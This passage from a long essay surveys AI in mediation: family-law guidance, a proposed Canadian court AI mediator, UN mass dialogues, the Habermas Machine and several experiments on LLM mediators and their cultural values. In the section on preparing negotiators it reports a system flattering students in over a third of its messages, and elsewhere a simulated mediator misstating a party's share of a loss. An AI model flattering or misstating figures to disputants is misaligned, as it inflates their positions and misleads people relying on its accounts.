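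The Family Mediation Council, which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, took a similar position in 2026. Family Law reported its warning about divorce decisions under the headline *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI*. The Council's members would lose work if couples turned to chatbots, but the warning may still be right.

The Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) lets mediators use AI tools if they check the output themselves, get their clients' consent and find out where the data goes. It also asks them to consider whether a tool could make them look partial. For example, if a mediator's software summarised a husband's account in three paragraphs and his wife's in one, she might reasonably wonder whether the mediator favoured him. In Australia, Legal Aid NSW's *Using AI in family law* is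 stricter on one point, telling people that they cannot use AI to record or transcribe a mediation.

Couples who avoid chatbots will have trouble finding a better service online. Byrom looked at eight companies listed as offering family law services in Britain and found that only three plausibly offered dispute resolution. None of the eight came under legal services regulation.

### A proposal for Canada's family courts

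In an August 2026 article for CBA National, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, Jason Ward argues that the courts themselves should provide AI mediation. Canada had more than 278,500 active family cases the year before, and by some counts as many as 80% of the people in them had no lawyer. Ward thinks most of these families would settle if they had structure, time and reliable information, but that there are too few neutral people to provide them.

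Each spouse would first complete a sworn intake alone, including questions about safety. The system would record what they already agreed on. For each remaining issue, it would state the law and the result a court could realistically reach, and give both spouses the same figure. It could also suggest options based on comparable cases, and it would draft the final agreement. A human supervisor would watch for trouble. If the couple failed to agree, a judge would receive the full record of the settled and unsettled issues and could usually finish the case without a hearing. The service would be free. Ward wants British Columbia to test it first.

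Giving both spouses the same figure is better than having each consult a separate chatbot that flatters them. Ward also wants the system to draw only on verified statutes, guidelines and decisions so that it could not cite a nonexistent case, though it could still misread a real one. Because the system would learn from past outcomes, it could also repeat any disadvantages they contain, so Ward calls for public audits by gender, income and region.

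Handing the record to a judge is harder to reconcile with mediation. Marsh could talk about a mother's tree because nothing said in the room would reach a court. A husband who knows the judge will see how far the talks got has a reason to concede little. Ward could reduce the problem by giving the judge only the signed terms and a list of open issues, without offers or private remarks.

Ward says the standard design may not apply at all to cases involving Indigenous family law, and that First Nations, Métis and Inuit governments must help design the service before it starts. He accepts that nobody has built the whole system yet. Britain's experience supports his call for a pilot before a national launch. Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge counted 45 AI tools in use or development in UK civil and family justice and advice services, and concluded that deployment was outpacing independent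 evidence about their effects, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*.

A design like Ward's would also need different starting rules in a state that applies religious family law. Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Justice runs an online conciliation service called Taradhi, in which a human conciliator works with the couple and their agreement becomes an enforceable document. An Australian-style suggestion would make little sense there because it treats what the couple own as one sum to divide. A Saudi wife generally keeps her own property and may separately claim any unpaid dower, the payment her husband promised at the marriage.

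### Screening for violence and coercion

Family mediators are supposed to find out before the talks begin whether one partner is afraid of the other. They usually see each person alone and ask about threats, injuries, control over money, and what would happen if that person said no. If the answers are worrying, the mediator can refuse the case, keep the two in separate rooms or refer someone for help. The aim is to detect violence and also coercive control, in which one partner dominates the other through a pattern of monitoring, isolation and intimidation, sometimes without physical violence.

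amica deals with the problem mainly by exclusion. It asks a few questions at the start, screens out unsuitable couples, and tells anyone who might be experiencing family violence not to use it. The body that runs it says that it is for couples who remain on speaking terms (AAP's *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce* reports this). Users confirm their identity by text message and email, which is meant to prevent one partner from impersonating or coercing the other.

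Text-only screening can miss abuse for several reasons. A controlling husband may be sitting next to his wife as she types, or may have her phone and passwords. In a private meeting, a mediator can at least make sure that he has left the room. A form also doesn't show whether someone answered "no" at once or after a long pause. And many people in controlling relationships do not call them violent, so they may not realize that an instruction for victims of violence applies to them. An Australian law firm, CGW (2025), adds that AI lacks the sensitivity to context that parenting disputes and allegations of violence require. A plan that gives each parent equal time can look fair to anyone who does not know about violence in the home.

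Ward concedes that even experienced professionals miss coercive control and that no checklist reliably catches it. He argues that software would at least present every question every time, and he would stop the mediation whenever either partner signalled a concern. Some evidence suggests that software can help. Legal Futures' *"No vision" on use of AI by family justice system* describes a machine-learning method that assessed the risk of domestic abuse better than the standard police protocol. But police can look up earlier calls and convictions, while a website may have only the information the couple provide.

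With present tools, the safest arrangement is probably for software to ask the standard questions and for a trained person then to speak to each partner alone, by phone or in person, before any bargaining starts. This would give up some of the savings that make online mediation attractive. The Family Mediation Council's *FMC News Releases* show that the profession is still working on its own methods, with a project on mediation after domestic abuse and a consultation on screening, both in 2025.

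### Mass dialogues in Yemen and Libya

Customary mediators in a communal conflict can speak to the heads of two clans, but a UN envoy to a country at war has to deal with millions of people, most of whom take no part in the talks. From 2020, the UN's political department tried to reach more of them with software from Remesh, an American company.

In these dialogues, a moderator asks several hundred people an open question at once, and they type their answers on a phone or computer. Each person then votes on a sample of the others' answers. The software uses those votes to estimate how the whole group would have voted on every answer, and shows within minutes which answers have broad support and where subgroups differ. The moderator can use this to choose the next question. The software had to handle Yemeni and Libyan Arabic as people write it, which differs a good deal from the formal Arabic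 of news and official documents.

In June 2020 the office of Martin Griffiths, then the envoy for Yemen, consulted more than 500 Yemenis in this way over two days. About a third were women. They discussed a national ceasefire, economic and humanitarian measures, and a return to political talks. In Libya, Stephanie Williams, the acting head of the UN mission, held several dialogues from late 2020, with up to about 1,000 people at a time. She took the results to the Libyan delegates negotiating a transition.

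The online UN consultations gave ordinary people a way into negotiations that armed men and politicians usually keep to themselves. But participants needed an internet connection, electricity and enough trust to type a political opinion into a UN system, so they were not a representative sample of their country's population. They also had no power over the outcome. An envoy can use a consultation to learn what people want, but not to make a militia accept it. The Libyan delegates agreed on national elections for December 2021, which never took place.

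### The Habermas Machine

*AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Unlike the UN's software, which sorted what people had written, the machine wrote new text for participants to agree on.

In groups of about five, people in Britain each wrote a private opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An LLM used the opinions to draft several possible group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combined the predicted rankings by a voting rule and showed the group the top-ranked drafts. The members rated and ranked these, then wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements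 by the same method, and the members chose between the first winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided at the end than at the start. The revised statements gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than would be proportional to their numbers. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the process with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to resemble the UK population.

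The human mediators were not professionals but other participants, paid to write good statements. They worked only in writing and could not talk with the group, so they could not do most of what a mediator does. The system's language model, Chinchilla, dated from 2022 and is far weaker than today's, so the 56% is now of historical interest, though the method is less dated.

Between April and July 2024, Konya and colleagues applied similar methods to a real conflict, working with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of Israeli and Palestinian organisations. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (2025) describes a process with more than 100 people, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Participants answered questions, voted on one another's answers and on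 statements drafted with an LLM, and ended with joint statements, including demands to world leaders. Each joint statement had the support of at least 84% of the participants on each side.

### Is a shared statement reconciliation?

Counting support separately on each side matters because an overall majority can hide one group's opposition. Suppose a country is split 80% to 20% between two groups, and a statement is endorsed by 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one. Overall, 78% of the population supports the statement, although most of the smaller group rejects it. A mediator who cited that figure as evidence of common ground would probably make the smaller group angrier.

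The Israeli and Palestinian statements pass this test, and any agreement across that divide in the months after October 2023 was an achievement. But all of the participants already worked for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the voters and fighters who had no part in it think. It does show that the two peace movements could speak together, which is useful to them.

Even a statement that most of both populations endorsed would fall short of reconciliation. The British groups had disagreed about policy, and their members had not killed one another's relatives. *Mato oput* requires a confession to a particular killing, compensation and a shared meal. A person who clicks "agree" on a phone does none of this, and the people on the other side may never learn who clicked. Polished wording could even hinder reconciliation if it replaced "we burned your village" with "both communities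 have suffered", which more people can endorse because it doesn't identify who was responsible.

Shared statements could still help a reconciliation begin. An Acholi go-between's work includes finding words that each side can bear to hear. An AI system could test many versions of those words with thousands of people in a few days, and could show leaders that their followers would accept more than the leaders had assumed. Someone with the standing to speak for each community would then have to say the words to the other side in person.

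## Do AI mediators do better than human ones?

Unlike the people who used the Habermas Machine, people who go to a mediator usually blame each other for a wrong. In experiments on such disputes, AI mediators have outperformed untrained people on several measures but have not clearly produced more agreements. One experiment compared an AI system with professional mediators, but only in preparing people for a negotiation that never took place.

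### Early tests

*LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) described a chat platform built on GPT-4. The platform searched messages for insults and offered the writer a calmer version, which the writer could send, edit or ignore. It also drafted messages for a human mediator and, as an experiment, could write to the parties directly. The researchers tried it only on invented disputes. In one, about a camera that broke in the post, the model's draft began to judge the case by attributing part of the responsibility to the packaging, and therefore to the seller.

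In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) compared a later model, GPT-4o, with people. They wrote 50 disputes of four messages each. For each dispute, a person and the model separately chose up to three kinds of intervention from a Canadian government list, such as suggesting a break or shifting the discussion from the past to the future. Both then wrote a message based on the person's choice. Evaluators who did not know which was which rated the model's choice of intervention as good as or better than the person's in 62% of cases, and its message as good or better in 84%.

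The first figure includes ties, which makes the model's lead look larger than it was. The evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 cases and the person's in 19. The human writers were also the researchers, none of whom was a trained mediator or a native English speaker. They sometimes misread the dispute or said who was at fault, and the evaluators marked them down for it.

Polished writing can also be a drawback. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), a study of abusive online arguments, found that LLMs wrote much longer and less readable mediation messages than people did. The human mediators also asked more questions. A careful paragraph may appeal more to an evaluator with time to read than to an angry person on a phone.

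### A quarrel over a jersey

Much of the later research uses one scenario from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated disputes with participants from more than 75 countries. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller refuses a refund, believing the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue by text about the refund, the two reviews and who should apologise, and after eight messages either can walk away.

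About 18% of these disputes ended in impasse, compared with 3.5% in a similar exercise where people negotiated a deal and had no grievance. In the disputes that ended in impasse, sellers tended to respond to the buyer's anger with anger, which made the buyer angrier.

Before the argument, each participant divides 100 points among four goals, and the points they earn determine their bonus pay. Suppose the buyer gives 57 points to getting a refund, 16 to having the seller's review removed, 14 to keeping their own review and 13 to receiving an apology. The seller gives 20 points to refusing the refund, 60 to having the buyer's review removed, 10 to keeping their own review and 10 to receiving an apology. If nobody apologises, three agreements score as follows.

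| Agreement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund, both reviews stay | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| No refund, both reviews removed | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| Full refund, both reviews removed | 73 | 60 | 133 |

Both sides do better under the third agreement than under the first, because the seller gives up a refund worth 20 points to get rid of a review worth 60. Interest-based mediators look for joint gains like these. But the seller would do even better under the second agreement, so a higher total does not mean that everyone prefers the deal.

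The researchers measure the room for such trades by integrative potential, which is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' priorities:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| |s|)

Here *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's lists of points. Their similarity is the sum, over all issues, of the buyer's points times the seller's points, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared points. The integrative potential is 0 if both sides have identical priorities and 1 if each cares only about issues that don't matter to the other. For this buyer and seller it is about 0.4.

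### When would an AI step in?

A mediator has to decide when to speak as well as what to say. Hale, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, gave GPT-4 the text of 1,782 jersey disputes between people. After each exchange, the model rated the need for a mediator from one to ten, based only on the conversation so far. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.16 in those that ended in agreement. They were also higher when participants later reported more frustration. The gap between failed and successful disputes widened as the conversations went on, so the ratings may partly reflect trouble that anyone could see by then.

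The researchers then asked novices, recruited online, to read some of the same disputes and write a message where they thought a mediator should step in. A separate group of 106 people each compared one novice's intervention with the model's, without knowing which was which. Of these, 71 preferred the model's and 35 the novice's. They rated the model's interventions 7.39 out of ten for how likely they were to lead to an agreement, compared with 6.33 for the novices'. But the disputes were already over, so no buyer or seller read the messages.

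In a second study, novices mediated 98 live disputes between a buyer and a seller. They helped little, if at all. The parties reached agreement in 81% of the disputes where the mediator spoke and 77% of those where the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mediators thought more highly of their own performance than the buyers and sellers did.

No AI took part in these 98 conversations. The researchers afterwards asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in, and compared its choices with the novices'. In the half of the disputes where the timing was most alike, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The underlying trend fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.05). Impasses were also rarer when the novice's and the model's reasons for stepping in matched, and this result was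 significant (p = 0.013).

Hale and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs could mediate well, but the timing result has a simpler explanation. Some of the novices who "acted like the AI" may just have had easy cases. A calm dispute gives both the novice and the AI reason to stay silent, and the measure treats two silent mediators as perfectly alike.

### A live test

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an AI mediator in live disputes. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because many human buyers do not get angry enough to need a mediator. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a novice human mediator and 59 had no mediator.

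The AI mediator used two models. After every message from the buyer or seller, the small, fast GPT-5 mini read the conversation and scored the need to intervene from one to ten. If the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both parties. Otherwise, the next party took their turn without a long wait. The human mediators read nearly the same instructions, with the same assumptions about what a mediator is for, and could also speak after every message.

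The AI and human mediators could both see how each side had divided its 100 points, which removed much of a mediator's usual work. The mediator between Marsh and Dunn had no such information and learned about the father's wheelchair only by asking.

| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Impasse | 47.3% with AI, 54.2% with no mediator, 58.0% with a novice | 0.53 |
| Seller's negative emotion | Fell significantly after the AI's messages only | 0.01 |
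| Seller's positive emotion | Rose after the AI's messages, but the three groups did not clearly differ | 0.11 |
| Points for both sides together | AI's advantage over novices grew with integrative potential | 0.056 |
| Seller's points | Same pattern | 0.04 |
| Buyer's points | Same pattern, but weaker | 0.16 |
| Suggesting a trade | AI did so after 38% of messages, novices after 7% | below 0.001 |

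The AI group had the fewest impasses, but the differences could easily be due to chance. With only 50 to 60 disputes in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference of ten percentage points, so it doesn't show whether an AI mediator helps people reach agreement.

The result on negative emotion is stronger. Another model, GPT-4.1, rated the negative emotion in each message on a scale from zero to one, and the sellers' average fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. People often calm down on their own after an outburst, so the researchers also took disputes without a mediator and marked the points where the AI would have spoken. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points.

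However, the measure combines anger, sadness and fear. When Hale and Gratch compared the model's ratings with people's, the two agreed moderately on anger but hardly at all on sadness or fear. The differences in anger and fear were not statistically significant on their own (both p = 0.07). It is also debatable whether a mediator should try to reduce negative emotion, since most professional mediators in a survey the paper cites said they encourage people to express their feelings freely.

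The result on joint gains is only marginally significant. It also compares the AI with novices and leaves out the disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that the AI found more value than the parties would have found alone. Both sides score zero if either walks away, so the points measure impasse as well as the quality of agreements. The advantage appeared where integrative potential was high, but it would have been below 0.1 between this buyer and a seller with the average priorities in this experiment, because both cared most about the refund.

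The clearest difference was that the AI proposed specific packages. In one, the buyer would return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, and both parties would update their reviews. One novice told the parties that they would "have to make some compromises". The AI and the novices wrote about equally often, 7.1 and 6.2 times per dispute. Specific proposals may well explain the joint gains, although the experiment did not test this.

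An AI buyer may be a poor substitute for a person. Just over half of all these disputes ended in impasse, about three times the rate in KODIS. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), LLMs played both sides of the jersey dispute. They expressed more anger than people did, and their anger varied less from one dispute to the next. Gemini 2.0 Flash walked away in 53% of its disputes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in almost none. The study did not include GPT-4o, but the difference between models suggests that a different buyer could have changed the results.

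The sellers were also role-playing. They had lost no money, had no real reputation to protect and would never deal with the buyer again. All of them lived in the United States. Models newer than GPT-5 might mediate better, but testing them the same way would have the same problems.

Whether novices are a fair comparison depends on the dispute. Rao and Keller would never hire a professional mediator over a $180 shawl, so their realistic alternative to an AI is no mediator. Compared with having no mediator, the AI calmed the sellers but did not significantly reduce impasses. A couple dividing a house and planning the care of their children could hire a professional, and would need to know how an AI compares with one.

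### Preparing people to negotiate

Bergen and Kraus (2026) used professional mediators in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, a study of pre-mediation, in which a mediator talks with each party alone before the parties meet. Mediators often skip this step. The paper cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators, which found that 34% had no substantive discussions before the first session in civil cases and 61% had none in family cases.

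Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them spent eight to ten minutes with an AI system and 18 with a professional. The AI system had four modules, all running on GPT-4o. One talked with the student, one estimated the student's priorities, one checked each message before the student saw it, and one wrote a report for a human mediator to use later.

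Trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts, from 2.80 to 3.47 out of five with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Students in both groups also became more confident that the negotiation would end well for everyone. Only those who talked with a professional became significantly more confident in their own negotiating. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the roommates' point of view. The AI was better at estimating what the students cared about, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

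Bergen and Kraus call the two kinds of preparation broadly comparable, but the study had so few students that it could have missed a sizeable difference. The students also never negotiated afterward, so nobody knows which group would have reached better agreements.

The AI system also praised or agreed with the students too much in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the professionals' rate of 18.9%. Students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking with the AI, by 0.20 points on average, but less important after talking with a professional, by 0.36 points. People who care more about every issue after preparation will probably find it harder to give way on any of them. Natalie Byrom warned of the same danger in family disputes.

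The researchers then told the system to affirm less, question vague answers and ask what the student would do if the plan failed. They also made the checking module stricter, so it rejected 22.2% of draft messages, up from 2.6%. With 22 new students, the rate of affirmation fell to 16.8%. The students became more confident negotiators, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. A system that challenges people may prepare them better but be less pleasant to talk to, which would be a problem for a company that depends on customers' ratings.

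### What the public thinks

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 survey of 488 people in Germany, chosen to match the population by age, gender and education. The respondents read a story about a tenant whose water turns brown and who takes her landlord to court. At the courthouse, an AI tool on a tablet explains the possible outcomes to each party and asks what terms they would accept. The tenant and landlord settle for a month's free rent.

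On average, the respondents rated their agreement that the benefits of AI mediation outweigh the risks at 3.28 on a scale from one (do not agree) to five (fully agree). That is slightly favourable, but opinions varied widely, and the story's happy ending may have raised the average. The researchers also described the tool as replacing a human judge, and many respondents wrote about judges in their comments, so the answers partly reflect views on AI adjudication.

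The risk respondents mentioned most was mistakes by the AI, followed by the lack of a human element, such as empathy. They saw savings in time and money as the main benefits, and fewer of them expected more neutral decisions. One respondent doubted that AI could help because it often adopts the user's opinion, which is close to what Bergen and Kraus found.

People who considered AI recommendations fair were more willing to accept AI mediation, while their opinion of the German legal system made no significant difference. Dissatisfaction with the courts therefore does not seem to attract people to AI mediators. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that AI services should be available alongside human ones and not replace them.

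These respondents knew the mediator in the story was an AI, but participants in the experiments often did not know when they were dealing with one. Hale and Gratch told the sellers after the dispute which of the other parties had been AI, and the system in the student experiment had instructions not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked. A court or company offering such a service would normally have to tell people this at the start. Some would then trust the mediator less, particularly those who think a person should hear their side.

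## Whose model of resolution do AI mediators embody?

Researchers decided in advance what the AI mediators in these experiments would do, and they drew mostly on American interest-based mediation. That tradition's influence is easiest to see in the instructions, screens and scores that developers choose. It is harder to tell what values a model would bring to a dispute by default, because most of the evidence comes from models advising one person.

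### How a model of resolution gets into a system

An LLM is first trained to predict text, so it learns about disputes from what people have written about them. In English, that includes negotiation manuals, self-help books and relationship forums. Elders who settle feuds in person probably leave far less text for it to learn from.

Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to produce more of the kind these raters prefer. If raters prefer answers that tell users a decision is theirs to make, the model will give more such answers. Outsiders can rarely check how the training text or the raters influenced a model, because companies publish little about either.

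The developer's prompt is easier to examine. Hale and Gratch told their AI mediator to act "neutral", to guide the parties to a "voluntary agreement", and to let them settle the dispute themselves if possible. Its reasons for stepping in included hostile language, deadlock, misunderstanding, an unreasonable demand and a request for help. A Galilean notable would accept some of these reasons, but he also begs a family to make peace, and a Navajo peacemaker scolds and teaches. The prompt allows for neither approach. It also leaves the model to judge which demands are unreasonable.

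The interface further limited how the dispute could be settled and who could take part. The buyer and seller had to take strict turns in a chat window and choose the terms of any deal, including an apology, from a menu. Neither the sick nephew who was supposed to get the jersey nor anyone else in the two families could join the chat.

Finally, developers decide what counts as success. In this experiment, the human mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3.00 if the parties agreed, depending on how much of the possible joint gain they achieved. They earned no bonus for helping the parties understand each other if the parties didn't reach a deal.

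The sellers' own points were based on the priorities they had stated before the argument. When Hale and Gratch asked again afterwards, the two rankings matched only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.58 (1 would mean an identical order). Some of the change may be due to carelessness, but some sellers had probably changed their minds about what mattered. Peacemakers and transformative mediators try to bring about such changes, which a score based on the original priorities doesn't count as success. The Habermas Machine was likewise assessed by how highly people ranked a statement, which measures endorsement but not repair.

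### Chinese disputes in a Harvard framework

Developers outside the United States also build this model into their systems. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system developed mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, in which LLMs play both the mediator and the disputants. The researchers took 330 civil disputes from a database published by China's Supreme People's Court and simulated their mediation in five stages adapted from a Harvard handbook of dispute resolution.

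In the preliminary stage, everyone receives the background. The parties and the mediator then introduce themselves, and the parties state their claims. In the third stage, the mediator receives the facts and proposes a solution with its legal basis. The parties bargain over it for up to five rounds, and the mediator writes a final proposal. This process is closer to evaluative than facilitative mediation, because the mediator suggests terms before the bargaining starts.

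The court's records describe how each case was resolved but omit the conversations to protect privacy. In one case about the sale of rights to a public flat, the mediators brought in a government pricing office, inspected the property and studied local rents. AgentMediation reduces this work to a list of facts that it gives the simulated mediator.

The researchers also gave the disputants strategies from the Thomas-Kilmann model, which classifies behaviour in a conflict by how assertive and how cooperative it is. They measured four results over more than 14,000 simulations. A mediation counted as successful if every party accepted the final proposal. Each simulated party rated its own satisfaction, and an LLM read the transcript and rated the consensus between the parties and the risk of a lawsuit. The table shows the results when all parties followed the same strategy. Satisfaction, consensus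 and lawsuit risk are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Strategy | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assigned | 82% | 54.8 | 71.0 | 24.0 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.1 | 76.3 | 19.0 |
| Compromising | 99% | 58.7 | 75.3 | 19.3 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.4 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| Avoiding | 37% | 44.7 | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.0 | 33.0 | 64.0 |

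A single competing party cut the success rate to 29%. Mediation succeeded in 36% of cases rewritten to add misconduct by a party, compared with 68% of those rewritten to add an outside event such as a natural disaster. With access to a legal database, the mediator cited 36% of the relevant legal provisions, up from 30% without it.

Chen and colleagues note that these results match established theories of social behaviour. Accommodating simulated parties, for example, nearly always agreed but were not very satisfied, which the researchers call "surface-level consensus". That is a real danger in mediation, especially where relatives or notables press someone to give way. But the match is weak evidence about people, because these parties were instructed to put the other side first and the theories were probably in the models' training data.

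The researchers also asked legal experts to compare 20 simulated mediations with versions that other experts had reconstructed from the same records. The raters found the two about equally good on most of 18 points. The points included whether the mediator declared neutrality, guided the turn-taking and proposed a lawful solution, but not whether the parties could get on with each other afterwards. In a separate check, experts agreed fairly well about the risk of a lawsuit (0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about satisfaction (0.34). Developers who want a reliable score therefore have a reason to prefer the lawsuit measure, even if the parties care more about satisfaction.

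The rating instructions also favour calm, explicit talk. Silence and hostile language count as signs of very low consensus, and a dialogue ready for formal drafting gets the highest grade. The clans at the *mato oput* ceremony in Pajule were shouting shortly before they ate together, and a rater following these instructions would have given them a very low score.

#### The dead sheep

In one sample case, a villager named Jian, who is too ill for heavy work, looks after Zhang's sheep in return for help with planting. The sheep eat chemically treated corn outside a third villager's shed, and 34 die, a loss of about 50,000 yuan. Zhang wants compensation from Jian and Jiang, who owns the corn.

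The simulated mediator, in the role of a people's mediation committee worker, promises neutrality and suggests that Jian bear 50% of the loss, Jiang 30% and Zhang 20%. After several rounds of haggling, the final proposal is that Jian pay 23,500 yuan and Jiang 6,500, both within months, while Zhang bears the other 20,000. Jiang must also put up a warning sign, and Jian must buy insurance before doing similar work again.

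Nobody apologises or asks who will help Jian with the planting. A favour between neighbours has become insured labour. A real people's mediator could have invited relatives or other villagers, who might have raised these matters.

The mediator also misstates Zhang's share of the loss. Halfway through, it proposes that Jian cover 45%, Jiang pay 5,000 yuan and Zhang "take on 15 percent". On a loss of 50,000 yuan, the other two payments would leave Zhang with 45%. Zhang keeps bargaining on the basis of 15%. The final proposal then puts his share at 40%, and the system would record a success if he accepted it.

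Chen and colleagues say their framework could work across legal systems and cultures because the handbook and the Thomas-Kilmann model are widely recognised. But wide recognition shows only that a method has spread. Avruch and Lederach criticised exported mediation training on much the same grounds in the 1990s. Chinese legal experts did find the simulations realistic, so the framework may describe some Chinese court mediation quite well, though the villagers might judge it differently.

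### What values do models express by default?

No prompt covers every situation, so an AI mediator sometimes has to rely on the model's default behavior. In April 2026, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this behavior by putting ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a student wants to leave a degree that their parents chose and borrowed money to pay for. In another, the user feels nothing for the person their family is arranging for them to marry.

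The audit covered ten countries and varied the language of the question and whether the user named a country. Two other LLMs rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared these ratings with benchmarks from a survey of values in each country. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. It was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the benchmark, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

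At least four of the audit's ten benchmarks measure the wrong thing, including the one behind the largest gap for any dilemma. For the dilemma about a woman's career after marriage, the audit uses item Q75 to measure attitudes to gender, but the World Values Survey (2023), the source of the benchmarks, lists Q75 as confidence in universities. For the dilemmas about parents, managers and doctors, the audit uses Q71 to measure deference to authority, which the World Values Survey (2024) lists as confidence in the government. The audit therefore compares advice to Mexicans on whether to question a doctor with how far Mexicans trust their government.

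Averaging the audit's detailed figures shows how much depends on the benchmarks.

| User's country | Average rating of the advice | Average benchmark | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | -0.43 |

Nigerian and Japanese users got similar advice, so nearly all of the difference between their gaps comes from the benchmarks. The scaling adds to the problem by limiting some gaps to one direction. No answer could count as too individualist for Japan on the four dilemmas where its benchmark is 5, the maximum, or as too collectivist for Nigeria on either marriage dilemma, where its benchmark is 1.

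Ratings of the advice averaged above the midpoint of 3, towards the individualist end of the scale, for every country, though only just for India. Answers to American users averaged 4.23, and answers were generally less individualist when a user named another country. This suggests that the models tilt moderately towards individual choice but partly correct for it when told where a user lives. The raters were also LLMs, however, and may share the tilt. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the tilt comes from English-language advice, from human raters in individualist societies, or from users who reward answers they like, but the audit did not test these explanations.

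#### Choosing among ten answers

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) had 17 models choose answers to 2,182 dilemmas, rather than relying on survey benchmarks. Each dilemma had ten unlabelled answers, each reflecting the values of one of ten groups of countries in GLOBE, a study of culture in 62 societies. A model with no preference would choose each group's answer 10% of the time.

| Group of countries | Average share of choices |
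|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo (English-speaking) | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, and its average share rose to 23.9% on family dilemmas. Rahman and Salam describe the Nordic answers as egalitarian and consensus-driven. The models chose Sub-Saharan African answers slightly more often than English-speaking ones, so American individualism does not easily explain the results. When explaining their choices, the models most often cited loyalty to one's own group and seldom cited assertiveness or equality between men and women.

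A mediator with these leanings would tend to seek consensus and avoid confrontation. That suits facilitative mediation better than traditions in which a peacemaker scolds the parties or a rabbinical court has to say who behaved badly.

But an OpenAI model, o3, wrote all ten answers to each dilemma. Human reviewers checked that the answers were reasonable and distinct, but the "Nordic" answer is one model's idea of what Nordic people would say, and it may simply have been the most agreeable of the ten. All the questions were in English. Rahman and Salam sometimes call the pattern a "trend" instead of a bias because a preference is not necessarily harmful.

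They also found that models resembled others from the same developer more than others from the same country. The choices of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were closer to those of Anthropic's and Meta's models than to those of Qwen, which is also Chinese. A court in China that switched from an American model to a Chinese one would therefore not necessarily get a mediator closer to Chinese traditions.

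### Does the language of the prompt change the answer?

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, asked OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE the same questions in Chinese and English. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", chose pairs of overlapping circles to represent relationships, and judged whether someone's behaviour came from personality or circumstances (MIT Sloan, *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*). Both models put more weight on the group and on context in Chinese than in English. GPT also tended to prefer an insurance slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English.

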